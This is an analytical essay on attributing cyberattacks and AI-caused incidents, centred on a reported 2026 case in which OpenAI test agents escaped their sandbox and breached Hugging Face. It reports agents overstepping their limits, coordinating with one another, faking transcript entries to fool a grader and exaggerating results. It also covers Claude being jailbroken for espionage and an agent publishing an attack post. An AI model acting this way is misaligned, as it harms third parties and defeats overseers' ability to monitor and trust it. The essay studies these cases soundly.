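The intelligence agencies' report of January 2017 shows how uncertainty can rise as questions become more political. The CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) all concluded that President Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to influence the election. They also agreed that he had wanted to improve Trump's chances, but the CIA and FBI had high confidence in this judgment and the NSA had only moderate confidence. Someone could reasonably have accepted that Russia stole the emails and still doubted its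 motive. In public argument, people tended to merge the two questions into one about whether Russia had helped Trump win.

Skeptics also pointed out that the FBI had never taken possession of the committee's servers and had relied on copies from CrowdStrike. The objection was weak, because an exact copy of a disk contains the same data as the original. But CrowdStrike was working for the Democrats, so people who distrusted Democrats had a reason to distrust the evidence. In July 2018, prosecutors charged twelve Russian military intelligence officers and said the officers had invented Guccifer 2.0. Three days later, standing beside Putin, Trump said he saw no reason why it would have been Russia. The next day he said he had misspoken.

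The disagreement over who was behind the SolarWinds hack began within the Trump administration. In December 2020, security researchers discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to network software made by the Texas company SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, and the hackers used it to spy on a much smaller number, including nine federal agencies. On December 18, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said the Russians were pretty clearly responsible. The next day, Trump wrote on Twitter that the media were afraid to discuss the possibility that "it may be China (it may!)".

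Trump offered no evidence for this. In the same message he suggested that someone might also have interfered with voting machines in the election he had just lost, so a different culprit would have suited his account of the election. Attorney General William Barr sided with Pompeo two days later. In January 2021, the FBI, the NSA and two other bodies jointly said that the hackers were probably Russian, and in April the Biden administration named Russia's foreign intelligence service.

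The technical evidence played little part in this argument. A Republican voter who wanted to follow the party's leaders could have blamed either Russia or China. Some people who repeated Trump's suggestion may have been expressing loyalty rather than a belief about who hacked SolarWinds.

### When the accused government names its own culprit

A government that rejects an accusation can also publish one of its own. Rupp notes in *Striking the Right Balance* that public attribution has become popular with many states, including Russia and China. A long dispute between China and the United States is one example.

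In 2023, the United States and its allies said that a Chinese state-backed group, which Microsoft had named Volt Typhoon, had broken into the networks of American power, water and other infrastructure. China's national computer virus center responded in 2024 with several reports claiming that American agencies and companies had invented the threat. It pointed to Marble, a leaked CIA tool that can insert foreign-language text into a program to mislead investigators.

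Marble shows that the CIA could forge this kind of clue, but not that it did so in this case. The argument also does not apply to much of the American evidence. Volt Typhoon mostly used programs already on its victims' computers, so investigators had little foreign code in which to find misleading text.

In April 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the infrastructure attacks at a private meeting with American officials a few months earlier. Within days, police in the Chinese city of Harbin said they were seeking three alleged NSA employees, whom they accused of attacking the computer systems of the Asian Winter Games there in February. In October, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the center that keeps the country's official time.

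China's new accusations could be true without clearing it of the earlier accusations against it, since the two countries spy on each other. But they make it harder for people in other countries to decide whom to trust, because the two governments accuse each other and keep much of their evidence secret.

Egloff argues in *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia* that the published record of cyberattacks gives a skewed picture of who attacks whom. Most companies that investigate attacks are based in Western countries and rarely expose Western operations, partly because of their customers and partly because of politics. Victims often keep quiet, and governments choose which findings to announce. Egloff would like universities to do more independent investigations. This might help with trust, but universities would still lack the intercepted messages and human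 sources that often decide the hardest cases.

### How much certainty people want before retaliating

Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, tested how people respond when a government isn't sure who attacked. They gave 2,025 Americans pairs of hypothetical cyberattacks on the United States and asked which course of action they preferred. For example, intelligence sources might be 70 percent certain that China was responsible for one attack and 40 percent certain that the United Kingdom was responsible for the other. The scenarios also differed in the form of retaliation and the risk of escalation, so the researchers could estimate how much each detail mattered.

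Support for retaliation fell as certainty about the culprit fell. Shandler's university, Georgia Tech, described the study in *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) and reported that the public's threshold for supporting retaliation was about 60 percent certainty. But the threshold depended on the suspect. At 50 percent certainty, participants leaned more toward retaliation against China than against the United Kingdom. Whether the suspect was an ally or a rival mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats.

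This may be partly reasonable, even though it looks like prejudice. Participants might have taken the 50 percent as a summary of the technical evidence alone, then adjusted it because China is much more likely than the United Kingdom to attack the United States. Retaliating against an ally by mistake could also do more damage. But if the intelligence sources had already taken China's record into account, participants who raised the figure because of that record would be counting it twice. The published threshold can't show how participants reasoned.

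The threshold also measures willingness to retaliate, which is different from belief. A person might be 90 percent sure that Russia was responsible and still oppose retaliation for fear of a war. Real governments rarely give a percentage. They are more likely to say they have "high confidence", or simply to name a country, which leaves people to guess how certain the officials are.

Even so, the results suggest how a partisan gap could open when both parties' supporters trust the same officials. If Republicans need less certainty to act against a rival, an announcement that China was probably responsible for a disaster could divide the parties over how to respond. An announcement that an ally's company was probably responsible could have the opposite effect.

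### Victims and onlookers

Other research suggests that people are more willing to name a culprit when their own country is the victim. In one experiment, 402 American adults read about a fictional terrorist bombing that caused hundreds of casualties. Intelligence and media reports pointed to an invented group, the Sons of Freedom. The researchers varied whether the attack happened in the participants' own country or abroad, and whether the group had claimed responsibility.

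When nobody had claimed the attack, 51 percent of people whose own country was the target were at least somewhat confident in blaming the Sons of Freedom, compared with 34 percent of onlookers, who had read the same evidence. When the Sons of Freedom had claimed the attack, there was no clear difference between the two groups of respondents.

The researchers think anger explains part of this, because angry people want someone to blame and feel more certain than the evidence warrants. When asked to choose the word that best described how they felt, 33 percent of participants in the target country chose anger, compared with 20 percent of onlookers. The researchers estimated that anger accounted for roughly 4 of the effect's 17 percentage points. This estimate is less certain than the 17-point effect, because they randomly assigned participants to a country but could not assign them an emotion.

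The experiment didn't measure how quickly people made up their minds, and "somewhat confident" is a modest standard. It also concerned a bombing. The researchers expected cyberattacks to make people less angry because they are usually less dramatic and less deadly, but one that killed hundreds of people might cause much the same reaction as a bombing. A fictional attack probably causes less anger than a real one, so the gap between victims and onlookers could well be larger in practice.

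If so, a government's own citizens might accept an accusation that its allies doubt, and the government might mistake its citizens' confidence for confirmation. The experiment can't show whether the angry participants were right more often, because the story never revealed who was guilty.

People's earlier opinions also affect how they see an attack. In *Fear over facts*, Dor, Shandler and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same people immediately before and after a cyberattack on an Israeli hospital. They concluded that people interpreted the attack to fit their preconceptions about how dangerous cyberattacks are. This is stronger evidence than a single poll taken afterwards, because the researchers knew what people had thought before the attack. But the study concerns how threatened people felt, not whom they blamed.

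Other surveys have found that people are reluctant to call an attack cyberterrorism, whatever its consequences, when the attacker is unknown, an individual, or a group of hackers. So who is named as the culprit can affect how people classify an event as well as whom they want to punish.

### Schulzke on the period of uncertainty

The political scientist Marcus Schulzke argues in *The Politics of Attributing Blame for Cyberattacks and the Costs of Uncertainty* (2018) that while people don't know who carried out a cyberattack, they rely on a narrow range of explanations from political elites and tend to blame familiar enemies.

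He gives several reasons, which Egloff summarizes. People dislike ambiguity when something unexpected threatens them, so they settle on an explanation before investigators have a good one. They have little information except what prominent people tell them. After a bombing, reporters can visit the site and speak to witnesses, but the victim of a cyberattack may be able to hide that it happened. An existing conflict then makes one suspect seem obvious, and the accusation makes the conflict seem worse.

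Over a longer period, Schulzke expects uncertainty to encourage conspiracy theories. True accounts of cyberattacks, like conspiracy theories, often describe a small group working in secret to cause harm, so people who can't inspect the evidence will find it hard to tell them apart. He also thinks delays make it difficult to hold politicians to account. Responsibility for computer security is spread over many agencies and companies, and voters may have split along party lines by the time investigators work out who failed.

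Schulzke's argument fits some of these cases better than others. The Olympics attackers seem to have relied on people's readiness to blame a familiar enemy, and Trump's remark about China pointed to another. But in the Sony case, some experts doubted that the obvious suspect was responsible, and they turned out to be wrong. Anyone who always doubted the first official account would have been wrong there too. Schulzke asks only that politicians and journalists avoid rushing to judgment and explain that attribution takes time, so that people remain open to what investigators find later.

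That advice is hard to follow after a deadly attack, because a government that says nothing leaves others to explain what happened. It could instead announce what it knows about how the attack happened and say that it doesn't yet know who ordered it. This would separate the more certain findings from the less certain ones, much as Rid and Buchanan recommend, but the public might not wait to learn who ordered the attack.

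### What would change if an AI were a suspect

Much of this would apply to an AI disaster. Investigators would probably learn how it happened before they learned who was responsible, and the most persuasive evidence might be secret. If the disaster came during a crisis with China, many Americans would suspect China before anyone had examined the records. A government or company under suspicion could publish a rival account, and an attacker could plant evidence to frame an AI system or its developer.

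The comparison is weaker here because the public might disagree about whether an AI disaster was an attack at all. In all the disputes above, almost everyone agreed that people had deliberately carried out an attack, and they argued about which people. Georgia Tech's account mentions an incident at a Florida water plant that the media reported as a major cyberattack but that resulted from an employee's mistake. People could easily mistake an AI agent's error for an attack too.

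Some of the usual methods of identifying hackers would also work less well. Lunch breaks and slang can reveal something about human hackers, but an AI agent can work all night and write in many languages. Investigators could conclude that only a government had the resources to build Stuxnet. As AI systems reduce the resources needed for difficult attacks, this reasoning will rule out fewer suspects.

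Tracing an attack to a particular account or computer might also reveal less about who was responsible if an AI agent carried it out. Investigators can ask who gave a human hacker orders, but with an AI agent they also have to ask whether anyone ordered the attack. The account's owner might have requested it, or might have asked for something harmless and known nothing about the attack. Evidence that an AI acted alone has to come largely from the system's instructions and records, which traditional cyber investigators have had little reason to collect.

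Uncertainty about the cause of a cyberattack would give several parties an excuse. A government that had used an AI system to attack a rival could say that the system had malfunctioned, and a criminal could also blame the software. A developer whose system had malfunctioned could say that foreign hackers had taken control of it. In each case, tracing the attack to a particular computer might not show which explanation was true.

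The experiments on retaliation offer little guidance here, because every scenario named a country to retaliate against. If a rogue AI or an accident were the cause, there might be no such country. People might then direct their anger at the developer, or they might find a foreign attack more believable because it gives them someone to punish.

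## What investigators can establish about an AI's role

To blame an AI for an attack or other harm with confidence, investigators would have to show that an AI carried out the harmful actions and identify which AI it was. They would also need to know what its instructions were, whether an outsider had manipulated it, and whether it behaved as its developer intended.

| What investigators need to know | Useful evidence | Who usually holds it | How it can mislead |
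|---|---|---|---|
| Did an AI act? | Logs of actions on the affected computers | The victim | A person with ordinary automated tools can also work fast and all night |
| Which AI was it? | Usage records for the model | The developer or hosting company | A model running on the attacker's own machines leaves no such records |
| On whose instructions? | Prompts, and messages from other agents | The user, and whoever runs the agent | A user can delete prompts, or hint at a crime without asking for it |
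| Had an outsider manipulated it? | The files, web pages and messages the agent read | Whoever runs the agent | A planted instruction may have had no effect |
| Did it depart from what the developer intended? | Training records, test results and internal messages | The developer | The developer may redescribe its intentions afterwards |

Many AI models also write out their reasoning as they work. This text, which researchers call a chain of thought, can show what an agent was trying to do. But the model generates it like any other text, and it may leave out what actually produced the behavior.

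Investigators with the same model and settings can also rerun the AI many times in roughly the same situation, which they can't do with a human suspect. Suppose the agent in the invented power failure opens the breakers in 40 of 100 runs with the planted document and in 2 of 100 without it. If the document never keeps the agent from opening the breakers, about 2 of those 40 blackouts would have happened anyway. The chance that the document was a but-for cause of the original blackout is then (40 − 2)/40, or 95 percent. If the agent opened the breakers in 30 of 100 runs without the document, the chance would be only 25 percent.

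Repeat runs are less useful if the developer has withdrawn the model, or if the agent was interacting with hundreds of other agents whose behavior nobody can reproduce exactly. Both problems arose in July 2026.

### Five days without a culprit

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) called the attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The software directing the agent looked like a tool for security research. Although the company had more than 17,000 recorded events, it did not know which model the attacker had used. It suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The company reported the break-in to law enforcement. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging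 Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) noted that the company had still not publicly attributed the attack to anyone.

All four explanations were possible at this point. Hugging Face's guesses suggested human misuse, since both involved an attacker who had found a way around the usual restrictions. That attacker could have worked for a foreign government, because the announcement didn't identify a person or a country. The resemblance to a security research tool was consistent with an accident, such as a test that had got out of control. A rogue AI was also possible, because a log of an agent's actions cannot show whether anyone asked for them, and there was a recent precedent. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, OpenAI had described a separate case on July 20 in which a pre-release model escaped its test environment and posted to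 GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

The best evidence was at OpenAI, which did not yet know it was involved. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to some of its own agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, the two companies connected their investigations on July 20. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Those credentials had been exposed on the public internet, so another attacker could have found them too. But Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account that OpenAI had traced to its agents. An attacker trying to frame OpenAI might have planted the server's name, but would have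 had trouble planting matching records inside OpenAI.

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well a model can exploit software weaknesses, and had deliberately made them less likely to refuse such work. The models broke out of the test environment, reached the internet, and attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold material that would help them pass. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

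The Record also noted that the two companies described different entry points, which made their accounts appear contradictory. Each company had seen a different part of the same attack, and OpenAI's later report included both entry points as steps in it.

OpenAI's admission left little reason to suspect a foreign government or a criminal. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, an analysis for security professionals, concluded that no external adversary was involved. It also advised readers to treat OpenAI's account as marketing until someone independent had corroborated it, because admitting that a model is dangerously capable also advertises it. The advice was reasonable in July, but an admission that exposes a company to lawsuits is still more believable than an accusation against a rival.

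Some details changed over the following week. OpenAI first described the stronger of the two models as "pre-release", then said on July 28 that it was a research prototype never meant for the public. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such corrections are not a failure of public reporting, but that silently changing a claim would be.

### From two models to 700 agents

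OpenAI published its technical report on August 26. On the same day, two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published their own, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

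The figure of roughly 700 agents startled people partly because earlier coverage had confused agents with models. In July, the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* had described two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger pre-release model, as two agents. A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, each as a separate agent with its own task. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* contrasted the new figure with "one or two agents", but investigators had not discovered any more models. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of the pre-release internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

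The correction still matters for deciding what caused the break-in. Few of the 700 agents would pass the but-for test, because so many others were trying the same things. An investigator who looked at one agent by itself might conclude that it made almost no difference.

### What the two reports agreed on

Both reports blamed the same two models, mainly the internal one, and neither traced the attack to a human order. OpenAI's summary of its findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), refers to dangerous actions "that no human directed". According to Wijk and colleagues, the test instructions told each agent to use one particular weakness in its target program and warned that it would fail if it did anything else.

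Both also emphasized that some of the tasks seemed impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent stuck on one of them posted the board's first message, a request for ideas. This is good evidence against the theory that an outsider set up the board to recruit OpenAI's agents.

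It was harder to establish whose instructions the agents followed, because they instructed each other. One agent acted as a coordinator, and 9 of 30 agents picked at random had received assignments that led back to it. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run its code because doing so would cause unauthorized harm to a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. The instruction it followed came from another agent, not from a user, its developer or an outside attacker.

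The accounts differed somewhat on the agents' motive. In July, OpenAI said the agents wanted the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers. But the agents assumed that an automated grader would check how they had obtained the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the grader. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the grader and 89 in finding solutions, so most had both motives. An AI sorted these motives, and the investigators did not have time to check its work closely. OpenAI's August summary still treats the search for solutions as a main motive but also describes the preoccupation with the grader. OpenAI's grader did not check how agents obtained their answers, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

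### How the records could mislead

Hugging Face had logs of the agents' actions, while OpenAI had their written reasoning, and the two records gave different impressions. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's detailed account. Because the agent had only simulated destructive commands to the company's cloud services, Carreira concluded that it "wasn't trying to break things". Forlini went further and wrote that the AI had not known it was hacking.

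The agents' written reasoning contradicts her. One agent decided to continue after writing, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognized that the attack was outside their task but rarely stopped because of it. A few refused to take part. Carreira may still have been right that the agents avoided destroying things, but he could not tell from his logs what they had recognized about their task.

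Some of the agents had tampered with OpenAI's records as they worked, which suspects in most investigations have no way to do. About 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained faked entries, in which the record of a command or its result did not match what had happened. The agents' stated aim was to fool the grader. The fakes that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

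To check for missing records, the investigators picked 100 random messages and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board, although many transcripts had small gaps.

There were also about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, which was far too much for three people to read in six days. They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They caught it making errors and taking the side of the agents it was reading about. They did not catch it lying but were not confident that they would have. This is a serious weakness, especially for summaries of why hundreds of agents did something, which are harder to check than a count of messages, a fairly easy thing to verify.

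### What OpenAI intended, and what its training rewarded

OpenAI intended its agents to hack, but only inside the test and against the targets it had assigned. It had also trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and both traits contributed to the attack.

Its training may also have encouraged the cheating. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the internal model, it found growing rates of complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files or for the code that graded the task, which training had then reinforced. So although OpenAI did not want the agents to act as they did, their behavior was perhaps fairly close to what it had rewarded.

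OpenAI also missed several chances to stop them. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May. On June 27, staff responding to an alert traced some suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop it. The company already had software that monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

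After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model would attack the surrounding computer systems while attempting ExploitGym. Giving the model the standard ChatGPT instructions and software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. This suggests that the test conditions were an important cause, which favors calling the incident an accident. But a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. If 5 percent of 20,000 agents would misbehave under test conditions, 10 would still misbehave after a hundredfold reduction. The new tests also can't recreate what happened when hundreds of agents influenced each other.

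### What OpenAI withheld

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it had given the agents. Wijk and colleagues described the instructions in general terms, but the wording could matter. An agent that ignores a clear order to stay within its assigned target departs further from its instructions than one whose prompt also urged it to succeed by any means.

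OpenAI also removed from the outside report some information about how it had trained and used the internal model. Under the terms of the investigation, it could remove anything not already public. The investigators said that, apart from the cuts they pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its model for the analysis.

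The limits on what the outside investigators could examine were probably more important. They could not run the internal model themselves, so they could not try to reproduce its behavior under different conditions. The seven questions they had agreed on with OpenAI did not cover how the behavior arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. OpenAI addressed some of this in its own report, but the investigators did not see that report before publication or check its claims. The outside evidence is therefore much stronger on what the agents did than on how far OpenAI was at fault. A government could demand more, and CyberScoop reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI shortly before the reports came out.

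### The November 2025 espionage campaign

In the July incident, a company attributed an attack to itself. Eight months earlier, in November 2025, Anthropic announced that an outside group had used its Claude model to try to break into about thirty organizations around the world and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic said with high confidence that the group worked for the Chinese state. It estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making a handful of important decisions. The attackers had persuaded Claude to help partly by pretending to work for a legitimate cybersecurity firm.

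Some security researchers were unconvinced because Anthropic had published little that they could check. Companies that expose a hacking group usually list technical traces, such as the addresses of its servers or samples of its software, so that others can search their own systems for them. Anthropic's public report listed none. Critics also suspected the company of exaggerating what its product could do.

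A full list of traces would have let other companies confirm the break-ins and perhaps link them to a known group, but not check how much of the work Claude did. That would have required the conversations between the attackers and Claude. Those conversations would also show that people had asked for the attacks, which makes this a much clearer case of misuse than the July incident. They would be less likely to reveal who employed those people. Anthropic was therefore well placed to establish that its AI had acted on human orders, but linking the attacks to China required the same kind of judgment as attributing any other cyberattack.

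Claude's own statements were not entirely reliable either. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its results to the attackers, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. An investigator who believed everything it said would have overestimated the damage.

### The February 2026 dispute over a blog post

A much smaller case was harder to classify. In February 2026, an AI agent submitted code to an open-source software project, whose code anyone can inspect and offer to improve. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helped maintain the project, rejected the submission, and a blog post attacking him appeared under the agent's name. The Wall Street Journal reported that an AI had bullied him.

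The Internet Governance Project, a group that studies internet policy, doubted that the agent had acted on its own. It asked whether a person had created the agent's accounts, told it to submit the code, set rules for its blog posts, or told it to react angrily to rejection. Investigators could answer most of these questions from the agent's prompts and account records. But the person running the agent would hold many of those records and have a reason to say that the agent had acted alone.

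In some of its other questions, the group assumed that an AI company might have staged the episode as an experiment. It cited a photograph of Anthropic's chief executive in the newspaper article as evidence of a publicity campaign, but the photograph is very weak evidence of one.

If the person running the agent had ordered the attack on Shambaugh, this would be human misuse. If they had asked only for useful code, it would look more like a rogue AI. But they might instead have given the agent a combative personality and permission to publish anything, without mentioning Shambaugh or imagining what it would write. People who knew all of this could still disagree about whether the agent had acted on its own.

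The Internet Governance Project claims more broadly that evidence of AI autonomy disappears once the details of an experiment come out. The July incident is a partial counterexample. As investigators learned more, it became clearer that nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. But they also learned about the impossible tasks, the reduced safeguards and the training that had rewarded cheating, which are the sort of human choices the group expects to find.

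### Which explanations evidence can separate

Investigators can often distinguish human misuse from the other explanations, because prompts may show whether a person asked for the harm. They can also distinguish a foreign attack from other misuse if they can find out who that person was working for. They may be unable to answer either question if someone has destroyed the records, but more evidence would usually help. Cases are difficult when a person only hinted at what they wanted, or a government only encouraged a hacker.

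Evidence is much less helpful for deciding whether an incident was an accident or the work of a rogue AI. The July incident fits both descriptions. The agents were rogue in that they went well beyond what OpenAI intended, and many recognized in writing that they were doing so. But it was also an accident, since no person intended the harm and OpenAI had overlooked warnings and left its monitoring off.

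Whether to call the Hugging Face break-in an accident depends partly on what counts as intent. If an agent intends a result when it writes down a goal and pursues it, then the agents intended to break in, and "accident" is the wrong word. If only people can have intentions, the agents were faulty equipment, however sophisticated their plans. The complete transcripts would not settle this, because both sides already accept what the agents wrote.

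People may also disagree about what counts as control. One person may say that OpenAI lost control of its agents when they escaped the test environment, which makes the agents' behavior seem like the main cause. Another may say that OpenAI never had control, because it had reduced the agents' safeguards and relied on a test environment that they could break out of. That description makes OpenAI's decisions seem like the main cause. OpenAI's unpublished records could show how careless those decisions were, but even proof of gross negligence would not rule out that the agents had gone rogue.

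## How the July 2026 incident was explained to the public

The break-in at Hugging Face is the closest thing yet to a real test of whether people would agree that an AI had caused a disaster. It was a mild test because the damage was small and OpenAI admitted its role within days. According to The Record, the intrusion reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, and Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models. People would have had more to argue about if the attack had shut down hospitals and the developer had denied its role.

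After the admission, people argued mainly about whether the models had gone rogue or OpenAI had been negligent. Some thought the story was a publicity stunt, and others thought the models had merely followed their prompt.

### A rogue AI or a careless company

In its first announcement, OpenAI wrote that its models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym", the hacking test they were taking, and had gone to extreme lengths for a narrow goal. It did not use the word "rogue". News organizations added the word and attributed it to the company, including the German broadcaster DW in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) and the Associated Press in a story that ABC News ran as *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). The headlines were fair in substance, since nobody at OpenAI had asked for the attack, but readers would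 have thought the company had chosen the word.

Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book against building superintelligent AI, told the AP that people should take the incident as "a warning shot to not make them smarter". He thought this would probably require global collaboration. The worry is that a more capable system with the same flaw could do far more harm. For example, technology journalist Casey Newton wrote in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* that a model that can escape its test environment might eventually copy itself to another part of the internet.

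In August, OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot", but it concluded that developers needed stronger safeguards and should slow down when those safeguards fell behind. Soares wanted much more than that. So people who agreed that the models had gone rogue could still disagree about what lesson to draw.

Marcus Hutchins, a security expert and hacker, thought the incident mainly showed OpenAI's recklessness. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, he complained that the company had reduced the models' guardrails, run them in a badly isolated environment, and not watched them closely enough to stop them. Later reports supported him on the guardrails and the monitoring. His criticism of the isolation is more debatable, because the models escaped through a software flaw that nobody had known about. But one of OpenAI's teams had already seen an agent reach the internet without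 permission in late May, so the company had some warning that its isolation could fail.

Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a media lab in Bavaria, objected to the word "rogue". He summed up the companies' message as "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model". He also thought that reporters on deadline tend to repeat a press release's framing. That worry is reasonable in general, but it is a weaker criticism of OpenAI because reporters had added the word themselves.

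Hutchins and Soares disagreed about which fact to emphasize, but they did not really contradict each other. Hutchins's complaint about weak guardrails only matters if the models were likely to misbehave without them.

### A publicity stunt

Some people thought the announcement was advertising. One Bluesky user told Newton that a company dependent on investors was claiming to have a secret and extremely powerful model. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, made the argument more carefully to the AP. He said that OpenAI had always described its models as dangerous, and that investors took this to mean the models were powerful. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a motive to impress investors.

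The tone of the announcement added to the suspicion. Hutchins said that if a person had committed the same hack, lawyers would have written the statement, not the marketing team. Heather Ceylan, head of information security at the software company Box, found the story a little too neat because OpenAI came across as a responsible adult and Hugging Face as a champion of open collaboration. Outsiders also had to rely on OpenAI for evidence of the models' reasoning. Three days after the admission, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions and said the company was still investigating.

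Newton called the stunt theory ridiculous. He noted that OpenAI had lost control of its models, that they had hacked one of its partners without the company noticing for several days, and that law enforcement was involved. He acknowledged that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' abilities, but he doubted that the benefit was worth being known for a product nobody could control.

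The timing also counts against a stunt. Hugging Face announced the break-in before it knew that OpenAI was responsible, and its logs pointed to OpenAI, which would probably have had to admit its role eventually. The attack can't have been invented unless Hugging Face and the outside investigators were all lying. OpenAI may still have tried to make the best of an embarrassing event, as companies often do. Newton's cost-benefit argument is weaker against that possibility, because a company that has to admit its role anyway has little to lose by making the event sound impressive.

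### A machine that only followed its prompt

Another Bluesky user told Newton, "The only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action." On this view, it is a mistake to say that a model wanted or decided anything. The best evidence for it came from OpenAI, which wrote that its test prompted the models to pursue "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". OpenAI had also removed the models' safeguards, so it had little reason to be surprised that they hacked.

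Newton agreed that talk of a model's values and intentions can excuse the people who built it. But he argued that AI companies can be responsible for their models and still not fully control them, and that the incident showed both. The models had attacked Hugging Face because their training had made them go to increasing lengths to pursue objectives, not because anyone had programmed them to attack it.

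A third group told Newton that the models had only imitated the hacker stories and science fiction in their training data. He thought this was probably true to some extent but irrelevant, since a company under attack does not much care where the attacker got the idea. He added that if fiction about dangerous machines makes machines dangerous, people should worry more.

Newton is not a neutral judge. He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, and he was answering people who had replied angrily to his own post, who are unlikely to be the best critics. His main point still holds up well, since the test instructions called for hacking but not for this particular hack.

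Many Americans held similar views about AI before the incident. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. About 42 percent at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, "can only do what humans tell them to do", and 33 percent disagreed. Yet 65 percent agreed that such systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions. Since 42 and 65 add up to 107, at least 7 percent of respondents agreed with both statements. Perhaps they meant that the company should be held responsible, or had not thought about the question much. A pollster who asks whether "the AI" was to blame for a disaster may not learn which of these people mean the machine itself.

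### Which disputes were about facts

Published evidence largely settled whether the attack happened as OpenAI described and whether anyone told the models to attack Hugging Face. Why OpenAI published its statement in the form it did is also a factual question, but the best evidence would be in the company's internal messages.

Newton and the Bluesky user could have agreed about every command the agents ran, so their dispute over intent was mostly about words. Much of the disagreement between the rogue AI and negligence explanations was also about words, but the choice of words affected who looked guilty. Klingebiel objected to "rogue" for that reason, and Newton had some sympathy with him.

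People could agree about what OpenAI did and still disagree about how negligent it had been, because they could differ over how much care it owed. Zahra Timsah, who runs a company that sells AI governance software, told the AP that monitoring after the event was not enough. She compared safeguards to seat belts and brakes, which have to be in place before the car moves. Thickstun told the AP that the abilities that let models attack also let them defend, and other experts saw the hack as part of the trial and error of improving such models.

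None of these disputes divided people neatly by party. Some users of Bluesky, a site popular with the left, dismissed the incident, while some of the loudest demands for oversight came from Trump's supporters.

### Criticism of the White House from both sides

About two weeks after OpenAI's admission, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post reported that Democrats and conservative supporters of Trump both blamed his ties to the technology industry for what they saw as a weak response. By then Anthropic had also disclosed that some of its models had hacked into three companies' systems.

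Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a large conservative following, said there was "too cozy a relationship" between AI companies and government staff. He said he opposed the administrative state but still wanted a basic system of regulation. Amy Kremer, who helped organize the Trump rally that preceded the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, accused the industry of building "a moat around the White House". Among Democrats, Senator Ron Wyden said Trump was absent because he thought the billionaire owners of AI companies were on his side, and Representative Greg Casar said Trump was too busy cashing in to protect jobs or national security.

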